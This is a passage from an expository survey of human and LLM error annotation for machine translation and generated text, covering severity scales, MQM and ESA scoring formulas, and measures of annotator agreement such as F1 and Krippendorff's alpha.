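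When one of the reference experts marked a major error (level 4 or 5), the expert being compared marked an overlapping span 65.3% of the time. The figure fell to 54.0% when that mark also had to be at level 3 or higher. The expert being compared therefore rated roughly one in six of the major errors that both found at only 1 or 2. This test is fairly lenient, since a 3 is one level below major and passes even if the reference expert chose 5.

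Language models had the same difficulty. GPT-4.1's figure fell from 72.7% to 53.1%. DeepSeek-V3.2's fell only from 60.7% to 53.4%, but a model that rates most errors as serious will rarely fail this test, and DeepSeek-V3.2 rated about six errors per translation as major or critical, whereas the experts rated about one. Popov and colleagues conclude that judging severity is a different ability from finding errors.

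The problem remains even with only two levels. In Kocmi and colleagues' study, one group of MQM annotators marked about six times as many errors as the other, yet both groups rated 33% of their errors as Major. The first group therefore marked far more errors at both levels. If it had only added minor errors that the other group ignored, its share of Major errors should have been lower. The other group may have missed many serious errors, or the two groups may have used different thresholds for Major, since fewer than half of their overlapping marks had the same severity.

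### Errors in image descriptions

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?*, tested whether some kinds of error seem worse than others when everything else stays the same. They took nine images of people, one of them for practice, and had two native Mandarin speakers write a correct description of each. The writers then changed one Chinese character at a time to introduce an error in the person's age or gender, or in the colour or type of a piece of clothing. A man playing tennis in a yellow shirt became a woman, a boy, a man in a yellow coat or a man in a purple shirt.

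Twenty-five university students rated the faulty descriptions on a slider from 0 to 100, where a higher score meant better quality. They saw the image for half of the items and the correct description for the other half. Nobody told them that the descriptions contained errors. These are the average scores implied by the estimates in the study's statistical model:

| Error | With the image | With the correct description |
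|---|---|---|
| Gender | 25.2 | 25.7 |
| Clothing colour | 32.7 | 38.5 |
| Age | 52.8 | 50.9 |
| Clothing type | 53.4 | 59.3 |

The kind of error had a large effect on the scores. The image had a smaller effect, making errors in colour and clothing type seem worse but leaving the other scores about the same. An error's severity can therefore depend on what the reader has to compare it with, which is another reason not to assign each error type a fixed severity.

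Four language models rated the same descriptions, though the two DeepSeek models worked only from text because they could not process images. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 rated gender errors as the worst, as the students had, but rated colour errors as slightly milder than age errors. The students had judged colour errors to be worse than age errors, scoring them about 16 points lower. The models' difference was too small to be statistically clear, so the safer conclusion is that they lacked the students' sensitivity to colour, not that they reversed the students' order. ByteDance's Doubao reproduced that order when it worked from text, though it separated the errors less clearly. Giving GPT-4o the image lowered its scores by about 32 points for every kind of error.

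Sun and colleagues suggest that the human brain processes colour through distinct mechanisms, and that the models have learned social norms about gender but not this sensitivity to colour. The experiment recorded only ratings and response times, so it can't confirm that explanation. The human ranking can also differ between experiments. In an earlier experiment (van Miltenburg and colleagues, 2020), online participants who saw the image and the correct description together judged colour errors the most severe, followed by gender, clothing type and age.

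On Scarecrow's scale, most of these errors would probably be level 1, since a sentence about a woman in a yellow shirt is easy to understand. The students rated gender errors most severely, yet Scarecrow's training example of a trivial error is "she" used for a man called Paul. The difference may be due to context, since a reader of the story about bees still knows who found them, while the main purpose of an image description is to describe the person correctly.

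### Two levels or more

Scarecrow could have provided good evidence on how many levels are useful, because workers chose a severity for each of about 41,000 spans, but Dou and colleagues barely analysed these labels. They released them for others to study and used them in one set of charts, multiplying each span's length by its severity. This weighting didn't change the order of the models and mainly made the averages less certain. It was a weak test, though, because it counted an error that ruins the text as only three times as bad as a trivial one. The team also removed level 1 Grammar and Usage errors from all their analyses, because annotators varied too much in marking them.

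The best argument for two levels is that annotators have only one boundary to learn, and the evidence suggests that even this is difficult. Having only two levels also limits ESA less than it would other schemes, because annotators can express finer differences in the overall score. In the tutorial, "stayed inside" and the missing dog are both Major errors, but the first translation gets 20% and the second gets 5%. MQM annotators don't give an overall score, so two translations with the same number of Major errors look the same however bad the errors are.

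The argument for more levels is that a two-level scale can group very different errors together. In Popov and colleagues' data, levels 2 and 3 account for about 73% of the experts' marks, and both become Minor when converted to MQM. The experts used the two levels almost equally often, so they evidently thought the distinction was worth making, though the totals don't show whether they applied it to the same errors. As with error types, researchers can merge levels after annotation but can't split them.

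More detailed annotation takes longer. Popov and colleagues' experts needed a median of 14 minutes per segment, compared with about 68 seconds for ESA annotation of the same language pair at WMT in 2025. The five severity levels account for only part of the difference, because the experts also chose error types and scored accuracy and fluency separately. Two levels and an overall score are probably enough for an organiser who only needs to rank systems. A company that publishes safety instructions has good reason to add a Critical level, provided it first defines which mistakes count as critical.

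## Turning marked spans into scores

A researcher comparing two systems, or a client deciding whether to accept a translation, usually needs a score rather than a list of marked errors. Someone has to choose a rule for converting the marks into a score, and two reasonable rules can rank the same texts differently.

### The formulas

Suppose an annotator marks n spans in a text of T tokens. Each span has a length in tokens, a severity, and a weight that the organisers have set for errors of its kind.

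| Score | Formula | Better texts score |
|---|---|---|
| Span count | n | Lower |
| Span coverage | (sum of the span lengths) / T | Lower |
| Coverage × severity | (sum of each span's length × its severity) / T | Lower |
| MQM weighted sum | Sum of the weights | Lower |
| ESA score | None, since the annotator enters a number from 0 to 100 | Higher |

Each score describes one annotator's pass over one text, and researchers average the scores over annotators and texts. Dou and colleagues count a pass without marks as zero. Even simple counts need averaging, because some models' texts get more passes than others. In their main comparison, workers made 6,234 marks in 2,055 passes over GPT-3's text, or about 3.0 marks per pass. They made fewer marks in GPT-2 Small's text, 3,694, but in only 809 passes, or about 4.6 marks per pass.

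The MQM sum uses the weights from *Experts, Errors, and Context*, in which Freitag and colleagues give a Major error 5 points, a Minor error 1 and a Neutral error 0. A Minor punctuation error counts for 0.1 instead, and a Non-translation, the label for a hopelessly garbled segment, counts for 25. Every segment scores between 0 and 25, because annotators mark at most five errors per segment and five Major errors also total 25.

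### Two invented texts

Text A and Text B are each 100 tokens long and treated as one segment. Text A has a one-token grammar error (minor, severity 1), a 12-token contradiction (major, severity 3) and a 20-token off-prompt passage (major, severity 2). Text B has no serious errors but contains ten two-token repetitions (all minor, severity 1). MQM has no error type for off-prompt text, but its weights still work here because they depend almost entirely on severity.

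| Rule | Text A | Text B | Which looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Span count | 3 | 10 | A |
| Span coverage | 33% | 20% | B |
| Coverage × severity | 0.77 | 0.20 | B |
| MQM weighted sum, no cap | 11 | 10 | B, barely |
| MQM weighted sum, at most five errors | 11 | 5 | B |

Text A's severity-weighted coverage is (1 × 1 + 12 × 3 + 20 × 2) / 100, or 0.77. Text B's equals its plain coverage because all its errors have severity 1. A is nearly four times as bad as B by this measure, but B is more than three times as bad by span count.

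The near tie in the uncapped weighted sum depends on the weight of a Major error. Text A scores 1 plus twice that weight, so it would tie with B if the weight were 4.5. With a weight of 4, A would score 9 and look slightly better than B. With a weight of 10, A would score 21 and look about twice as bad. The cap also has a large effect, because it discards half of B's errors and none of A's.

Coverage also depends on where annotators start and end each span. If someone marked only four tokens of the contradiction and nine of the off-prompt passage, A's coverage would drop from 33% to 14%, and A would look better than B. A's error count and weighted sum would stay the same. Those scores depend instead on how annotators split errors, and B's ten repetitions could arguably be one error. W3C's *MQM Terminology* defines "recurring error conflation", an option that lets several errors with the same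 type and wording count for less than their full number. If B's repetitions all used the same two words, this option could bring its weighted sum well below 10.

Most readers would probably prefer B, which is tedious but makes sense. A copy-editor estimating how many corrections each text needs might still want the span count, since B needs ten and A needs three.

### Where the weights come from

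Freitag and colleagues fixed the weight of a Minor error at 1 and tried weights from 1 to 10 for a Major error. For each weight, they used resampling to check how stable the ranking of systems was. Resampling means drawing many random samples from the same data and recomputing the result each time. A ranking that keeps changing depends too much on which segments were sampled. The researchers chose 5 because it best balanced a stable ranking with the ability to tell systems apart. This makes 5 a good weight for ranking translation systems, but it doesn't establish that readers mind one Major error as much as five Minor ones.

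"Experts, Errors, and Context" gives Minor punctuation errors a low weight because spacing and the style of quotation marks don't change the meaning, and a program can easily correct them. It counts these errors mainly to separate systems that are otherwise equal. A comma error that changes the meaning, such as leaving the comma out of "Let's eat, grandma", is Major and gets the full 5 points.

That decision probably affected the English to German results. Punctuation errors made up 20.3% of all marks but contributed under 2% of the machine translations' average score. The best machine system, Tohoku-AIP-NTT, scored 2.02 points per segment, ahead of OPPO at 2.25 and eTranslation at 2.33. But 0.067 of its points came from punctuation, five or six times as many as for either rival. If nearly all of its punctuation errors were Minor, as they were in the data as a whole, a weight of 1 would raise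 its total to roughly 2.6. OPPO would rise only to about 2.35 and eTranslation to about 2.4, which would put Tohoku-AIP-NTT behind both.

A different kind of evidence also supports a ratio of about 5 to 1. Kocmi and colleagues used the marks and overall scores from each ESA annotator to find the error weights that best predicted the scores. In the best fit, a Major error weighed 4.8 times as much as a Minor one. Part of this ratio may come from the annotators' tutorial, though, which told them to take off 20 points for a minor error and 80 for a major one.

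### Different versions of MQM

MQM has no single set of weights. *Experts, Errors, and Context* describes the standard's scoring mechanism as a suggestion that users may modify, and the published defaults have differed. Freitag and colleagues report that the standard recommended 10 for a major error, twice the weight they chose. *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* (2024) gives 1 for minor, 5 for major and 10 for critical, "as suggested by MQM". *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement* and *Preliminary Stage* both give 0 for neutral, 1 for minor, 5 for major and 25 for critical. A critical error therefore carries a penalty of 10 points under one default and 25 under another, so an MQM score means little without its weights.

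*Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* also reports a resampling check on translations of user-generated text. The researchers drew two random samples of 5,000 translations and compared the suggested weights of 1, 5 and 10 with three other sets. The suggested weights gave the highest rank correlation, which they took to mean the most stable scores. These weights also produced scores from -100 to 0, which suited the 100-point-scale prompts the researchers wanted to reuse.

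### Marks or tokens in Scarecrow

Dou and colleagues compared three of these rules by plotting span coverage, coverage times severity, and span count for each error type in text by GPT-2 Small, the larger GPT-2 XL, Grover, GPT-3 and human journalists. Grover has the same size and design as GPT-2 XL, but its developers trained it on news.

Weighting by severity left the order of the models unchanged for every error type. Counting spans regardless of length changed the order for Redundant, Self-Contradiction and Technical Jargon errors. It also showed progress more clearly on Grammar and Usage and on Encyclopedic errors. Improvement in both seemed to level off at GPT-3 when measured by coverage, but the number of errors declined more steadily.

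Redundant errors show why span length matters. GPT-2 Small tends to repeat single words or short phrases, as in dogs that are "starting to start". GPT-3 tends to get stuck on a topic. In one example, its output keeps rephrasing the advice to think about the task at hand and not about productivity. A worker might mark that whole stretch as one span. GPT-3 therefore has fewer Redundant spans than its coverage suggests, but each tends to be longer. A developer could miss the problem by looking only at counts, or overestimate how often GPT-3 repeats itself by looking only at coverage.

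For Self-Contradiction, GPT-2 XL and Grover swap places, but the difference between them is within the margin of error under both rules.

Scoring by coverage keeps a misplaced comma from counting as much as a ruined paragraph, but length is a poor substitute for severity. One wrong word can reverse the meaning of a safety instruction, while a long digression may be harmless. Multiplying length by severity helps, but a one-token error at the highest severity still adds less to the score than a mild four-token error.

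### Pass marks and text length

Span count and the MQM weighted sum both grow with the length of the text, which makes it hard to compare paragraphs of different lengths. Kocmi and colleagues give the example of a segment with two major errors, which scores -10 (they write penalties as negative numbers). If the source and its translation both appear twice in the segment, the score becomes -20, although the translation is no worse.

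Scoring models usually divide the penalty total by the length of the text. *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement* describes a raw scoring model in which the evaluator adds up the penalty points, divides by the number of words, multiplies by 100 and subtracts the result from 100. Users can also weight error types differently. A law firm might make Accuracy errors count for more than Style errors, and an advertiser might do the opposite.

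Raw scores are awkward to use because nearly all of them are close to 100. A legal translation client might accept five penalty points per thousand words, which is a raw score of 99.5. A client for technical help written by other users might accept 28 points, which is a score of 97.2. Few people could remember which score is acceptable for each kind of text.

In April 2024 the MQM Council published a calibrated model that puts these clients on the same scale. It takes four steps:

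1. Add up the penalty points, multiplying each error's severity points by the weight of its type.
2. Convert the total to penalty points per 1,000 words.
3. Choose a pass mark, such as 85, and the number of points per 1,000 words that is just acceptable. Divide the distance from 100 to the pass mark by that number to get the scaling factor.
4. Multiply the points per 1,000 words by the scaling factor and subtract the result from 100.

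In the paper's worked example, a translation has 15.6 penalty points per 1,000 words, for a raw score of 98.44. The client accepts up to 20 points and wants a pass mark of 85. The scaling factor is (100 - 85) / 20 = 0.75, and the calibrated score is 100 - 15.6 × 0.75 = 88.3, so the translation passes.

Suppose the legal client and the technical client both use a pass mark of 90, and each receives a translation with 12 points per 1,000 words. The legal translation scores 76 and fails, while the technical one scores about 96 and passes. Calibration makes the result easier to read but doesn't change which translations pass, because that depends only on whether the points exceed what the client accepts. Many companies also fail any translation that contains a critical error, whatever its score.

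The formula doesn't determine how many errors a client should accept. One organisation worked this out from its old evaluations, in which reviewers had marked errors but judged acceptability separately. Some translations with two or three errors had failed, while others with twenty had passed. The organisation calculated the average number of errors at the limit of acceptability, then tried several sets of weights and chose the one that came closest to that limit. It tested those weights on new translations by asking reviewers whether the scores matched their impressions.

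If tokens count as words, Texts A and B have 110 and 100 penalty points per 1,000 words. For a client who accepts 10 points and uses a pass mark of 90, the model would give them calibrated scores of -10 and 0. But both texts are too short for the model. *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement* excludes samples under about 250 words, unless the sample is the entire text, because a single error changes the result too much. For such samples it recommends statistical quality control, a set of factory inspection methods that estimate the risk of accepting a bad batch or rejecting a good one.

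The paper goes further and argues that scores for single segments make no sense. That is a fair warning to anyone who wants to use a score to accept or reject one paragraph. It is less of a problem for Freitag and colleagues, who average scores across a thousand or more segments per system, which cancels out much of the noise in individual scores.

### Errors in long documents

Dividing by length assumes that readers will tolerate twice as many errors in a text twice as long. A large buyer of translations found that its reviewers were less tolerant than that. They would fail a one-page sample for a single major mistranslation, and a seven-page sample for three or four.

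Gladkoff, Han and Gasova (2025), in *Non-Linear Scoring Model for Translation Quality Evaluation*, replace the linear error limit with a logarithmic curve, E(x) = a ln(1 + bx), where x is the length of the sample and E is the acceptable number of penalty points. The user calculates the constants a and b from the tolerances at two lengths. For example, if a buyer's reviewers accept at most one major error in one page and three in seven pages, then b is 1 and a is about 1.44. The limit at fifteen pages is then four errors, compared with fifteen under a linear rule of one error per page.

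To test the idea, they asked quality managers at three large companies to say, from instinct, how many minor errors they would accept in samples of one to twenty pages. At all three companies, the acceptable number rose quickly at first and then flattened out. The logarithmic curve explained about 94% of the variation in the answers, and the straight line only 4%. The line apparently did so badly because it had to start at zero, as it does when evaluators scale a limit in proportion to length. A line that could start anywhere would have fitted much better.

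The managers didn't read any translations for this survey, and instructions like "Don't calculate" may have nudged them away from proportional answers. Still, the ESA data similarly suggest that annotators weren't judging errors per word. Kocmi and colleagues found that the number of major errors in a segment correlated at -0.52 with the annotator's overall score. When they divided the number by the segment's length, the correlation weakened to -0.37. Dividing by length also weakened the correlations for minor errors and missing content. These results come from short segments rather than long documents.

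### A score the annotator enters

In ESA, the annotator looks at the marked errors and enters a score, so nobody has to choose weights or a length adjustment. Kocmi and colleagues argue that marking the errors first makes annotators' scores more accurate. The score also can't grow with the length of the text, and annotators can allow for one mistake that shows up in two places. The "burrata dimension" translation had two marks for a single wrong verb, and the annotator gave it 70%, whereas a weighted sum would have deducted points for the verb twice.

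Annotators can also distinguish between texts that have no marked errors. In the MQM data from WMT 2023, 30.8% of the segments had none and so tied for the best possible score. Other annotators rated segments from the same evaluation on a scale of 0 to 100 without marking errors, and they gave only 5.2% full marks.

To compare the two approaches, Kocmi and colleagues also calculated a weighted sum from the ESA marks. They checked both scores against the WMT 2023 MQM scores, using a rank correlation in which 1 is a perfect match. For one group of annotators, the correlation was 0.227 for the entered score and 0.170 for the weighted sum; for the other group, it was 0.250 and 0.236. The entered score correlated better in both groups, although the MQM scores are themselves weighted sums, which if anything should have favoured the weighted sum. But all four correlations are low, and the entered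 score's lead in the second group is small.

For texts A and B, an ESA annotator would have to weigh ten small repetitions against one contradiction and one digression. On the ESA scale, 33% means the text is hard to follow and has lost significant parts of the meaning, and 66% means it keeps most of the meaning. An annotator would probably put A closer to 33% and B above 66%, but another could find B's repetitions unbearable and reverse the order.

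The drawback of an ESA score is that nobody can trace it back to the marks. Text A's weighted sum of 11 consists of 5 for the contradiction, 5 for the digression and 1 for the grammar error, so anyone who disagrees can challenge a particular mark or change a weight. An ESA score of 40% has no such breakdown, and the annotator may have taken off points for something unmarked, which the tutorial allows.

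In the attention checks, ESA annotators scored the damaged translation lower than the original in 86% of cases but marked the random words in only 56%. So in at least 30% of cases, the score fell although the annotator had not marked the damage. MQM annotators, whose scores depend entirely on their marks, marked the damage in 76% of cases. Kocmi and colleagues consider a missed mark less important in ESA because the annotator can still lower the score.

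ESA's designers also accept its lack of error types, since they built it to evaluate systems rather than diagnose their faults, and someone can classify the marked spans later. Classifying the spans wouldn't make the score adjustable, though. If a client decides after the evaluation that style doesn't matter, a researcher with MQM data can set the weight of Style errors to zero and recalculate. With ESA, the annotators would have to score the translations again.

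## How far annotators agree, and how many errors they miss or invent

A score based on marked errors can only be as reliable as the marks. Text A, the invented 100-token text, has a one-token grammar error, a 12-token contradiction and a 20-token off-prompt passage. If a second annotator marks 8 of the 12 contradiction tokens, labels them Incoherent, and marks nothing else, the two annotators agree that something is wrong with those eight tokens but disagree about what it is, how far it extends, and whether the rest of the text has any errors.

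### Measures of agreement

Researchers often describe such a comparison with precision, recall and F1, taking one annotator's marks as the reference. With the first annotator as the reference, precision is the share of the second annotator's marked tokens that the first also marked, here 8 out of 8, or 1. Recall is the share of the first annotator's marked tokens that the second also marked, here 8 out of 33, or 0.24. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here 0.39. Swapping the annotators swaps precision and recall but doesn't change F1, so researchers can calculate F1 without deciding which annotator was right.

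Other ways of counting give very different results for the same marks.

| Measure | What counts as agreement | Result for Text A |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | Both annotators marked the token, or neither did | 75% |
| Span F1 | Two spans share at least one token | 0.50 |
| Token F1 | Both annotators marked the token | 0.39 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | As for raw agreement, corrected for chance | 0.24 |
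| Two Agree | Of the tokens that anyone marked, at least two annotators marked the token | 24% |
| Token F1 with types | Both annotators marked the token and chose the same error type | 0 |

Raw agreement makes annotators look the most consistent because most of the text has no marks. Artstein gives the extreme example of a text with over 19,000 tokens, of which only about 200 belong to the phrases annotators are looking for. Two annotators who each marked 200 tokens, with none in common, would still agree that 98% of the text should be left unmarked.

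Krippendorff's alpha is meant to correct for agreement expected by chance. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Researchers commonly want at least 0.667 before drawing even tentative conclusions. For Self-Contradiction in Text A, the annotators agree on 88 of the 100 tokens, but only because neither marked them, and alpha is slightly below zero.

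These calculations treat every token as a separate decision, although an annotator who marks a 20-token digression makes one decision. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, call span marking a "unitizing" task because annotators decide where the units are as well as how to label them. Kasner and colleagues rule out Cohen's kappa, an older chance-corrected measure for two annotators, because it needs a fixed list of items. *BAIT* (2026), a study of phrases in news articles that trigger cognitive biases, uses token F1 for much the same reason.

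Krippendorff also devised a version of alpha for free spans, unitized alpha, which compares how annotators divide up the whole text. In *Mining Legal Arguments in U.S. Corporate Case Law* (2026), annotators labelled passages by their function, and unitized alpha ranged from 0.454 for Procedural History to 0.879 for Background Facts. These annotators could expect a court opinion to contain background facts, whereas people looking for errors don't know whether a text contains any.

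Another measure, gamma, gives some credit for near misses. The audio annotation tool *Seshat* (2020) calculates it by measuring how far apart two annotators' marks are in position and category, then pairing the marks. The disorder is the sum of the distances between paired marks. To estimate the disorder expected by chance, the program cuts an annotation at a random point and swaps the two parts. Gamma is 1 minus the ratio of actual to expected disorder.

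Dou and colleagues tried gamma on Scarecrow but had trouble getting sensible pairings, and for pilot texts with twenty annotators the calculation needed more than 500 gigabytes of memory. *Estimating Agreement by Chance for Sequence Annotation* (2024) also describes how to estimate chance agreement on spans as an open problem.

### Ten readers of the same paragraph

Dou and colleagues report a figure they call Krippendorff's alpha for Scarecrow, and their own measure, Two Agree. Two Agree takes the tokens that at least one worker marked with a given error type and gives the percentage that at least one other worker also marked with that type. They also compared each worker with the other nine, counting a token as correct if any of the nine had given it the same label.

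| Error type | Reported alpha | Two Agree | Precision, one against nine | Recall, one against nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-Prompt | 0.71 | 61% | 0.88 | 0.31 |
| Incoherent | 0.73 | 49% | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| Redundant | 0.88 | 38% | 0.88 | 0.35 |
| Bad Math | 0.99 | 30% | 0.72 | 0.14 |
| Grammar and Usage | 0.72 | 30% | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| Self-Contradiction | 0.87 | 26% | 0.51 | 0.09 |
| Commonsense | 0.88 | 20% | 0.17 | 0.02 |
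| Encyclopedic | 0.98 | 12% | 0.22 | 0.03 |

The alpha and Two Agree figures for Grammar and Usage leave out the mildest errors. Including them would lower its alpha to 0.56.

The first two columns give nearly opposite impressions. Off-Prompt has the lowest alpha and the highest Two Agree. Encyclopedic has an almost perfect alpha, but a second worker confirmed only 12% of the marked tokens. Dou and colleagues warn that alpha can be deceptively high for a type like Bad Math, because 99% of tokens have no such mark. But alpha corrects for chance agreement, which should prevent this problem.

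Goyal and colleagues, who compared their own annotations of book and film summaries with Scarecrow's, report that Scarecrow's published alphas are observed agreement, with no correction for chance. They recalculated alpha with the correction for a random three of the ten workers and got an average of 0.14 across the error types, and 0.05 for the five types with the lowest values. The alphas in the table are therefore best ignored. Scarecrow workers agreed on the exact words and error type only a little more than chance would predict.

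Two Agree has a weakness too, since it tends to rise as more people annotate the text. When one of ten workers marks a token, any of nine others can confirm it, compared with only two others when there are three workers. Goyal and colleagues had three annotators per summary and still got a Two Agree of 67% for one error type, a character who appears without introduction.

| Error type in summaries | Alpha, experts | Alpha, crowd | Two Agree, crowd |
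|---|---|---|---|
| Character without introduction | 0.91 | 0.69 | 67% |
| Abrupt change of scene | 0.57 | 0.30 | 35% |
| Unexplained event or object | 0.25 | 0.10 | 11% |
| Inconsistency | 0.18 | 0.13 | 14% |

The experts were three of the researchers, and even they hardly agreed on inconsistencies. A new character is easy to spot because the name is unfamiliar, but to find an inconsistency, an annotator has to remember an earlier statement and decide that it contradicts a later one.

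Some of this disagreement was only about where a span starts and ends. When Goyal and colleagues treated overlapping spans as if they had the same boundaries, the crowd's Two Agree rose from 11% to 23% for unexplained events and from 14% to 23% for inconsistencies. Agreement improved much more when the comparison ignored the exact words and the error type. Alpha for whether a sentence contained any coherence error was 0.59 for the crowd and 0.77 for the experts.

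That is some support for backing off to coarser annotations, which Dou and colleagues proposed but did not test. Agreement was also higher than for overall scores, where three other workers rated the coherence of whole summaries from 1 to 5 with an alpha of 0.19. Part of the gap arises because answering a yes-or-no question about one sentence is easier than rating a summary of more than 500 words. But the workers who marked spans evidently saw many of the same problems, even if they highlighted different words.

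### Why one reader misses so much

The last two columns of the Scarecrow table suggest that one worker's Off-Prompt and Redundant marks are fairly trustworthy, because another worker confirmed 88% of the marked tokens. But the first worker marked only about a third of what the other nine marked between them. Dou and colleagues therefore recommend treating each annotator as high-precision and low-recall.

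The description doesn't fit every type. For Commonsense, 83% of the tokens that one worker marked had no support from any of the other nine. This figure probably comes from a smaller set of test paragraphs than the Two Agree figures. If two or more workers had marked a fifth of the marked tokens, as Two Agree indicates, at least a third of the individual marks would have had support. Either way, workers agreed much less on commonsense errors than on repetition.

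Recall also understates how well a worker finds errors, because the nine other workers' marks include false alarms and overlong spans. A worker who rightly leaves those tokens unmarked loses recall. A mark can also be right even if nobody else made it. In a summary of *Far from the Madding Crowd*, Gabriel Oak's reputation as a shepherd makes it hard for him to find work, and Bathsheba later decides to manage "the farm". Only one of three annotators marked these passages, but Goyal and colleagues consider both marks correct. The summary doesn't explain why being known as a shepherd would put employers off, or mention that Bathsheba has a farm.

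Adding annotators helps most with errors that a typical reader has a fair chance of noticing. If each reader independently has a 30% chance of noticing an error, all three readers in a group of three miss it about 34% of the time, and all ten in a group of ten miss it about 3% of the time. If the chance is only 5%, ten readers still all miss it about 60% of the time. An obscure false fact may be closer to the 5% case, especially in Scarecrow, where workers can't look anything up.

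False alarms also accumulate. If ten readers each make one unjustified mark in a different place, combining their marks adds ten false errors. Keeping only marks that two people made would remove most false alarms, but it would also remove the marks on both errors in the Bathsheba summary.

### Professional translators

Professionals who can check a translation against its source text agree more, though the difference is smaller than one might hope. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, Almaghout, Federmann and Gao compared independent annotations of the same translations in three data sets. The MQM data from WMT 2023 covers English to German and Chinese to English, with three rounds of annotation. The ESA data from WMT 2025 covers 14 language pairs. The third set, made for the study, contains multi-paragraph web texts in 70 language pairs, annotated twice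 using MQM.

The table gives the average F1 between two people for the public data.

| What had to match | WMT 2023, MQM | WMT 2025, ESA |
|---|---|---|
| Spans share at least one character | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| Characters inside the spans | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Spans overlap and both are major | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| Spans overlap and both are minor | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Segment has no errors | 0.10 | 0.47 |

The first row uses about the most lenient test possible, yet F1 is only about 0.5. The figures for major and minor errors are lower partly because two annotators who find the same error may give it different severities. The columns can't be used to compare MQM and ESA fairly, because the ESA data includes languages such as Maasai, for which annotators agreed especially poorly.

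In the MQM data, annotators hardly ever agreed that a segment was free of errors. Almaghout and colleagues attribute this to long segments and disagreement over minor errors. In a nearly perfect translation several paragraphs long, one annotator will usually find something to mark.

Agreement also varied greatly between error types. F1 was 0.37 for Mistranslation and 0.36 for Omission, but 0.07 for terms inappropriate to the context and zero for Register (language that is too formal or informal). Almaghout and colleagues point out that agreement is better for common types than for rare ones, but Awkward and Grammar, the second and third most common, reached only 0.19 and 0.18, about half the score of the much rarer Omission. An annotator can check the source to see whether something is missing, while judging whether a phrase is awkward depends more on taste.

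Agreement was also low for scores derived from the marks. For the WMT 2023 data, alpha for the MQM scores was well below 0.667, and alpha for the ESA scores in 2025 was below that threshold for nearly every language pair. The main exception was English to Egyptian Arabic, where alpha exceeded 0.90 because most of the translations were in the wrong variety of Arabic and were easy to agree on. The researchers estimated that about 60% were in Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian, and annotators following the guidelines gave these a score of zero.

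In the web texts, agreement on the scores for English to Hindi and English to Thai was close to zero or negative. Almaghout and colleagues suspect that one of the two annotation rounds was faulty. They also concede that 0.667 may be an unrealistic standard for agreement on such a subjective task. That seems fair, but lowering the standard wouldn't make a single annotator's score for a segment more reliable.

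### Hotels with errors that were not there

The figures were lower still in *Real-World Summarization* (Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood, 2025), where 124 crowd workers checked one-sentence hotel advertisements written by a language model. The workers compared each advertisement with a description of the hotel and marked anything incorrect, misleading or impossible to check. Two workers annotated each of the 496 pairs of advertisement and description.

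F1 between the two annotators was about 0.11 for hotels with shorter descriptions and 0.20 for those with longer ones. When overlapping spans counted as a match regardless of error type, F1 rose to 0.28 and 0.34. Differences in the choice of error type therefore caused a good deal of the disagreement, but the annotators mostly marked different places in the text.

Each worker also saw two attention checks, with errors meant to be obvious. One advertised a Dubai hotel's views across the Hudson River. Only 24% of the workers passed, despite pilot studies, screening and a promised bonus. When experts at the company examined 60 marks, they found no error in 32.

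The researchers think workers who couldn't quickly find a fact in the hotel description marked it as an error, even though the instructions encouraged them to search the page. Unjustified marks were more common for the longer descriptions, but agreement was also higher. Perhaps two workers sometimes missed the same fact and made the same false mark, which would raise measured agreement because it doesn't depend on whether the marks are correct.

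Schmidtová and colleagues conclude that crowd workers are unsuitable for subjective tasks with long inputs. Their evidence supports this for their own task, which paid £8 an hour before the bonus and had no long qualifying course like Scarecrow's. It is weaker evidence against using trained crowd workers.

### The audit of GPT-3's best text

Scarecrow's training didn't prevent false alarms either, and they nearly led to the wrong conclusion that GPT-3 wrote news paragraphs as cleanly as professional journalists. Dou and colleagues tested fourteen settings for how the model chooses its words. The best one always took the likeliest next token, with a penalty for tokens already used. Apart from reader issues, workers marked about as much of this text as of the journalists' articles. The mix of errors was similar too, though workers marked somewhat more repetition in GPT-3's text and more grammar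 errors in the journalists'.

To check whether the marks were legitimate, one of the researchers reread 160 of them, ten chosen at random for each of the eight error types in GPT-3's text and ten for each type in the human articles. The researchers left out marks on stray links and advertisements in the human articles and on a few similar oddities in GPT-3's text, such as a "Which?" apparently learned from Wikipedia's editing tags. They then weighted each type's share of legitimate marks by how common that type was.

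An estimated 48% of the marks on GPT-3's text were legitimate, compared with 9% of those on the journalists' articles. For the same number of marks, GPT-3's text would therefore have about five times as many real errors, a difference that the raw totals did not show.

By the same calculation, workers made 52 false marks on GPT-3's text and 91 on the journalists' articles, which also had fewer real errors. The workers may have expected to find errors, or mistaken a journalist's change of angle for a digression.

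The audit covered only ten marks per type, so changing one verdict moves that type's share by ten percentage points. One person gave all the verdicts and was, in the researchers' words, "simply" reading carefully. But the difference between 48% and 9% is too large for a few changed verdicts to erase. The audit also did not look for errors that all ten workers had missed. If GPT-3's errors were harder to notice than the journalists', the true gap would be larger.

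Dou and colleagues found in their pilot studies that most marks were real, but fewer than half were real in GPT-3's cleanest text, so the advice to trust individual marks doesn't always hold. They suspect that text from the weaker GPT-2 would have fewer false alarms. If so, as systems improve, a larger share of the marked errors will be annotators' mistakes. Researchers comparing very good texts should include human writing as a control, as Dou and colleagues did in Scarecrow, and have someone recheck a sample of the marks.

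### How many texts are enough

Rechecking deals with false marks, but a comparison can also be wrong because the sample is too small. To estimate this risk, Dou and colleagues started with over 200 GPT-3 paragraphs, each with ten annotations. They drew 50 paragraphs, counted the errors of each type, and repeated this 1,000 times.

Error counts varied more between samples of 50 paragraphs for some error types than for others. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was about 13% for Grammar and Usage and 14% for Off-Prompt, but 29% for Encyclopedic and 45% for Bad Math. A sample had 8.5 Bad Math marks on average, with a standard deviation of 3.8, so two samples from the same model could easily have 5 and 12. A researcher who saw those counts for two different models might wrongly conclude that one was much worse at arithmetic.

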